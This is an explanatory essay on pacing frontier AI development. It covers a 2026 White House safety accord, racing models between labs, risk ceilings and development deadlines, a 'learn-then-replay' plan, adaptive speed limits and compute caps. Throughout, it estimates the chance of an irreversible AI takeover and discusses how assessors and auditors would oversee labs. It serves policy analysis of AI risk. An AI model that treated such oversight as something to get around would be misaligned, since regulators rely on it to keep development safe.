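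On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team make sure these controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee also provide oversight. The commitments are voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). However, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making them binding.

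The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In Gan's model, an agreement like this can make AI safer but can't slow the race. If audits led every lab to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Labs would offset some of the added safety by racing faster, raising their capability research from 50 to 75 percent of computing power. If they devoted the same share to safety but also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1 percent. Making the Accord's audits compulsory would still leave each lab free to choose its speed.

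Opponents of government intervention warn that it would protect the leading companies. The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* makes a similar point about proposals to certify advanced models, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and political connections to handle a demanding process that startups and open-source developers lack. Gan adds that a common rule on speed would raise questions under competition law, because rivals would be agreeing to limit their own research.

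This is a good reason to be suspicious when leading companies ask for rules, and to keep them from writing the rules alone. But it doesn't show that pacing would fail to reduce risk. In Gan's model, two racing labs are considerably less dangerous than four, so a rule that kept newcomers out could make the race safer and also make the incumbents richer. The model doesn't measure what customers would lose from weaker competition.

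### When a careful group should hurry

The best case for speed begins with a rival who is less careful. So far, the group has treated a rival's launch as the loss of its own prize. Suppose instead that it doesn't care who succeeds and wants only to avoid a catastrophe. The rival has a yearly chance q of launching first, with a residual error of x. With e for the group's own residual error, the group should launch when

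e = (k + qx) / (k + q + r).

This is a weighted average of the error the group would tolerate without a rival and the rival's own error. The table shows the result when q is 10 percent, with the same starting error, background risk and rate of refining as before.

| Rival's residual error | Error the group should tolerate | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 23 years |
| 5% | 3% | 12 years |
| 10% | 5.5% | 6 years |
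| 30% | 15% | none |

A group has no reason to hurry if its rival is equally careful, even if it expects to lose the race. But if the rival's system has a 30 percent chance of error, the group should launch at once, with a 10 percent chance of error in its own. If it instead waited 23 years to reduce that chance to 1 percent, the rival would probably launch first, and the total chance of losing the future would be about 28 percent. Launching early can therefore lower the total risk, even though it makes the group's own system riskier.

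This works only if a successful launch stops the rival or makes its later launch harmless. If the rival would launch anyway, hurrying increases the danger from the group's own launch without removing the danger from the rival's. The formula also assumes that the rival's chance of error stays the same and that the group's decisions don't affect the rival's. If the rival is refining too, waiting is less dangerous than the table suggests. Hurrying may also lead the rival to drop its own precautions.

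The group may also be able to make the rival safer. If sharing its safety research cut the rival's error from 30 to 15 percent, the group could justify waiting a little over two years. Making the rival safer might be easier than winning a race, though the shared research may also help the rival finish sooner.

The racing models also give some support to Bostrom's advice to build quickly and then pause before launching. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a large enough lead lets the winner take full precautions. Fudenberg and Koh find that a leading firm sometimes does best to race briefly, then pause while its rival catches up. Both results depend on the leader using its lead to slow down, but a company can make money from its lead by continuing.

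Opponents of a moratorium often cite competition with China. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research institute, has argued that if the United States stopped alone, China would gain an enormous advantage. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) accept that being overtaken is a real danger. But they argue that racing could also provoke a war, for example by making one side fear that its nuclear deterrent will soon stop working, or could lead humanity to lose control of AI. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American race might prompt China to join it.

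Each side can easily mistake the other for the less careful one, because it knows its own precautions better than its rival's. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might produce an enormous explosion, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany would build a bomb, so he told his colleagues. Bostrom et al. credit this disclosure with starting Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project, but the work continued.

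## Can a limit on risk and a limit on delay both be kept?

A government can't ask its AI companies to wait for near-certainty if a foreign rival would overtake them first. It could set two limits instead. A *risk ceiling* caps the chance of catastrophe in any month, and a *development deadline* caps how much later the companies may reach each level of ability than they would at full speed. The two can conflict, because a lower ceiling requires more safety research before the deadline.

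### One percent a month

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* appeared in August 2026, a week after lab employees called for tools to pace AI development. It offers the US government four options:

1. a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers
2. minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research that companies must publish
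3. a rule that only models at least nine months old may help with AI research
4. a cap on existential risk, such as 1 percent per company per month, with independent assessors estimating the risk

The group thought the cap would be ideal if the government ran it well, because it would slow a company only when slowing down made the company safer.

The 1 percent comes from the scenario behind Gan's model of racing labs, in which full-speed development takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The group guessed that a cap could lower that chance to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. A 40 percent risk spread over 18 months and three companies is about 1 percent a month for each company. With a year's delay, development would take 30 months, and the monthly risk for each company would be closer to 0.6 percent.

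Even a 1 percent risk is very high by ordinary standards. The AI Futures Project points out that US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

The deadline depends on how quickly the rival can catch up. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but Chinese companies would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped, because they learn a lot from American models and algorithms.

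### What safety research has to achieve

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) builds a model from these figures and asks whether a regulator can guarantee both limits. Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Gan separates the danger of operating a system (*state hazard*) from the danger of advancing to a stronger one (*step hazard*). Slower development adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, unless people use the time to make the systems safer.

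Safety research does this by building a stock of knowledge, S, that protects every later system. The monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S),

where F is the system's ability and v is how fast F is rising. Without any safety knowledge, h(F) is the state hazard and k(F) is the step hazard per unit of added ability. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

Nobody knows the productivity of research, Gan's term for how much knowledge a month of it produces. In the scenario, a lab that uses its usual 5 percent of computing power for safety cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent each month. If it uses all its computing power for safety, it puts in 20 times the effort but progresses only 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. At that speed, halving the hazard takes 2.9 months.

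These numbers are judgments. Gan derives the 8.3 percent from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, and treats that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause. The 75 percent is also disputed, and Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk doesn't change how productive research must be, as long as the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion.

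### At least 17 months of research

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. At that rate, a catastrophe would come after 11 days on average.

Reducing a hazard 57-fold takes about 5.8 halvings. At 2.9 months each, they take at least 17.2 months before rounding. The deadline allows 30 months, which is 18 months for development at full speed plus a year of delay. If research is half as productive, the minimum doubles to 34.4 months and the lab misses the deadline. If productivity is below 17.2 / 30, or about 0.57, of the assumed level, the lab can't keep both limits, whatever order it does the work in.

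By the same calculation, bringing the final state hazard down to one in a billion a month would take at least 92 months of nothing but safety research at the assumed productivity. The lowest ceiling achievable in 30 months is about 0.24 percent a month. Each extra year before the deadline would lower that figure about 17-fold, if research stayed as productive.

### Learning first, then catching up

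These minimum times leave no computing power for building the system. Gan therefore describes a plan that a lab could carry out, called *learn-then-replay*. For the first 12 months, the lab spends all its computing power on safety research and its AI gets no more capable. The lab's computing power doubles every six months, so after a year it has four times as much and can repeat the full-speed path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The other seven eighths stay in safety research, and the lab reaches every milestone exactly a year later than at full speed.

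The plan stays within both limits if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. It needs more than 0.57 mainly because step hazard doubles the final danger, and offsetting that takes one more halving. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan neither finds a working plan nor shows that none exists.

If research productivity is 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. This comparison understates the plan's benefit because the 75 percent figure is based on a higher productivity, at which the plan leaves a 2 percent chance.

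This safety requires leaving customers without service for 30 months. They lose all of the value of the first two years of service, but 13 percent of the value over five years, because the later years, with better models and more computing power, are worth far more.

If the regulator could rule out any productivity below the assumed value, a plan that takes less service from customers would be enough. The lab would learn for 7.5 months and then give customers 39 percent of its computing power. Customers would lose 4.1 percent of five-year service, and the risk would again be 8 percent. Evidence about productivity is therefore highly valuable, because it could show that both promises can be kept and could reduce the service lost in keeping them.

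Both plans assume that what people learn from today's systems will also keep much stronger ones safe. If half of that knowledge stops being useful as systems get stronger, learn-then-replay needs 7% more productivity than assumed.

### When a later pause is better

A pause keeps the current system's state hazard going while people learn how to reduce the hazard still ahead. If a month of research reduces later hazard at rate m, the total hazard still ahead is A and the current system's hazard is w, a short pause lowers the total risk when

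m × A > w.

At the start of Gan's scenario, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause clearly helps. Near the end, the current system is dangerous and little hazard lies ahead. From about month 16, pausing with the usual amount of safety research makes a catastrophe more likely.

An early pause is therefore best unless later research is more valuable. Stronger AI might make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date. Gan tests both possibilities with a 12-month pause that moves the computing power for capability research into safety. If neither holds, the lab should pause at once, which leaves a 15 percent risk. If only productivity changes, tripling over the period, an immediate pause is still best. If instead half of early knowledge is lost, the best start moves to month 2, with almost no gain. Waiting matters much only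 when both happen, in which case the best start is month 9, which leaves a 27 percent risk instead of 30 percent.

A ceiling can rule out the best pause. In that last case, no 12-month pause of this kind stays under the original ceiling. With a ceiling about three times as high, the lab may start the pause only between months 13.5 and 15.8, because research done earlier wouldn't protect the final systems enough. The best pause in that window leaves a total risk of 32 percent, which is higher than the best pause would leave without a ceiling.

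The AI Futures Project preferred the risk cap to fixed shares of computing power partly because it thought time would be most valuable late in development. The table shows the total risk in Gan's model under several rules. All but the last delay development by a year, and the last causes no delay. Gan adjusts the underlying danger so that the risk at full speed is always 75 percent.

| Rule | Assumed productivity | Half as productive | Productivity triples as AI improves |
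|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ceiling | 65% | 96% | 10% |
| Only older models may help with research | 68% | 81% | 56% |
| Pause, with all computing power for customers | 63% | 67% | 62% |
| Pause, with more safety research | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16% | 40% | 12% |
| More safety research, paid for by customers | 46% | 60% | 39% |

The ceiling is the best rule in the last column and the worst in the middle one. If research is weak, a lab that reaches the ceiling late spends the extra year operating its most dangerous systems. These results assume the lab slows down only when the ceiling forces it to. A lab that prepared early, as in learn-then-replay, would do much better.

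A monthly ceiling on risk can also still leave the total risk high. Thirty months at Gan's ceiling add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than the chance at full speed. A cap on the total hazard would limit that chance directly.

### A speed limit that adapts to evidence

Gan's regulator has to choose a rule before learning how well safety research works, while the regulator in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) can respond to new evidence. In this model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and once a firm has scaled it up, nobody can scale it back. People learn about it by using it more widely and by waiting. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it is more eager to expand because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

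They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*. At each date, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology itself, given what it knows, and makes that the legal maximum. For example, it might allow a thousand users at first, then a million if six months pass without a serious accident. Below the limit, the firm chooses its own pace and pays no penalty.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, under their assumptions, this rule gives society the best worst-case result, whatever the firm learns and however eager it is. If the firm knows nothing extra, the regulator can't improve on its own best plan. If the firm has private evidence of danger, it may choose to go slower. Society also gains from that, because the firm is more eager than society, so a risk that deters the firm should deter society too. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is also the only such rule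 that the regulator would never have a reason to replace later.

The speed limit handles uncertainty better than a fixed ceiling, but a firm with good private evidence that its system is safe still has to wait. The regulator also has to form its own estimate of the danger, and the model doesn't include a rival who might overtake the firm.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a rule of this general kind. Companies would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. That is much less than the year in Gan's scenario, so most of the benefit would depend on the agency's willingness to extend the wait.

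### Can anyone measure the monthly risk?

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, describes limits on risk as more principled than limits on what an AI can do, but harder to apply. A 1 percent limit doesn't require the billions of tests that a one-in-a-billion limit would. But there have been no AI takeovers from which to estimate a rate, so assessors would have to rely on arguments about each system.

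By November, members of the AI Futures Project had turned against using such assessments to set the pace for now. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows how to make a convincing case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Westover adds that assessors would be under pressure to approve the model anyway, and companies could then continue with official approval. Westover compares the plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, with brakes that may be weaker than expected.

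This is a serious objection to using a ceiling by itself, and it has led the group towards limits that auditors can check. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies use at most 15 percent of their computing power to make AI more capable. They estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay rapid AI self-improvement by a year, but think this would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover.

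Auditors can measure computing power much more easily than risk, but whoever chooses the 15 percent figure still needs some idea of the danger. In Gan's model, such a rule fixes the delay in advance, and the risk then depends on how productive safety research turns out to be. A regulator could use the cap as the binding limit and tighten it when assessors find new dangers. The assessors' estimates would then affect the pace without having to be precise.

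Someone also has to decide where to set each limit. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, but which thresholds would be appropriate remained unclear.

### What a fixed ceiling leaves out

A ceiling of 1 percent a month stays the same whether a month's delay does little harm or a great deal. It is another "good enough" rule, like launching once the residual error is below 1 percent. The deadline accounts for the danger of losing the lead, but not for the people who die waiting. Even in his September call for slower development, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

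In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks the harm from too much regulation is minuscule compared with the harm from too little. She also doubts that a halt would last extremely long, which is the danger that worries Bostrom.

Gan is right about the first year of delay in her scenario. About 0.8 percent of people now alive die in a year, while learn-then-replay lowers the risk of catastrophe by 67 percentage points. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, the delay can be expected to save far more of them than die during it. Even if the risk at full speed were only 5 percent, the plan would cut it to about 0.3 percent. A second year could then remove at most another 0.3 percentage points, which is less than the share of people who would die waiting. For someone who counts only people now alive, a ceiling on risk that required the second year would be too strict.

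Some safety research needn't cause any delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers taking computing power from customers and using more of it for safety early in the period. Customers give up 11.5 percent of the service they would have received before the final milestone. The risk falls from 75 to 51 percent, and every milestone is still reached on time.

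People who want much lower risks than these will probably need a longer deadline. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and rejects a full pause. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If "very small" means one in a billion a month, Gan's figures support Lifland, since the research would take 92 months and only 30 are available. If a total risk of 2 percent is small enough, a year's delay could suffice, provided that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes.
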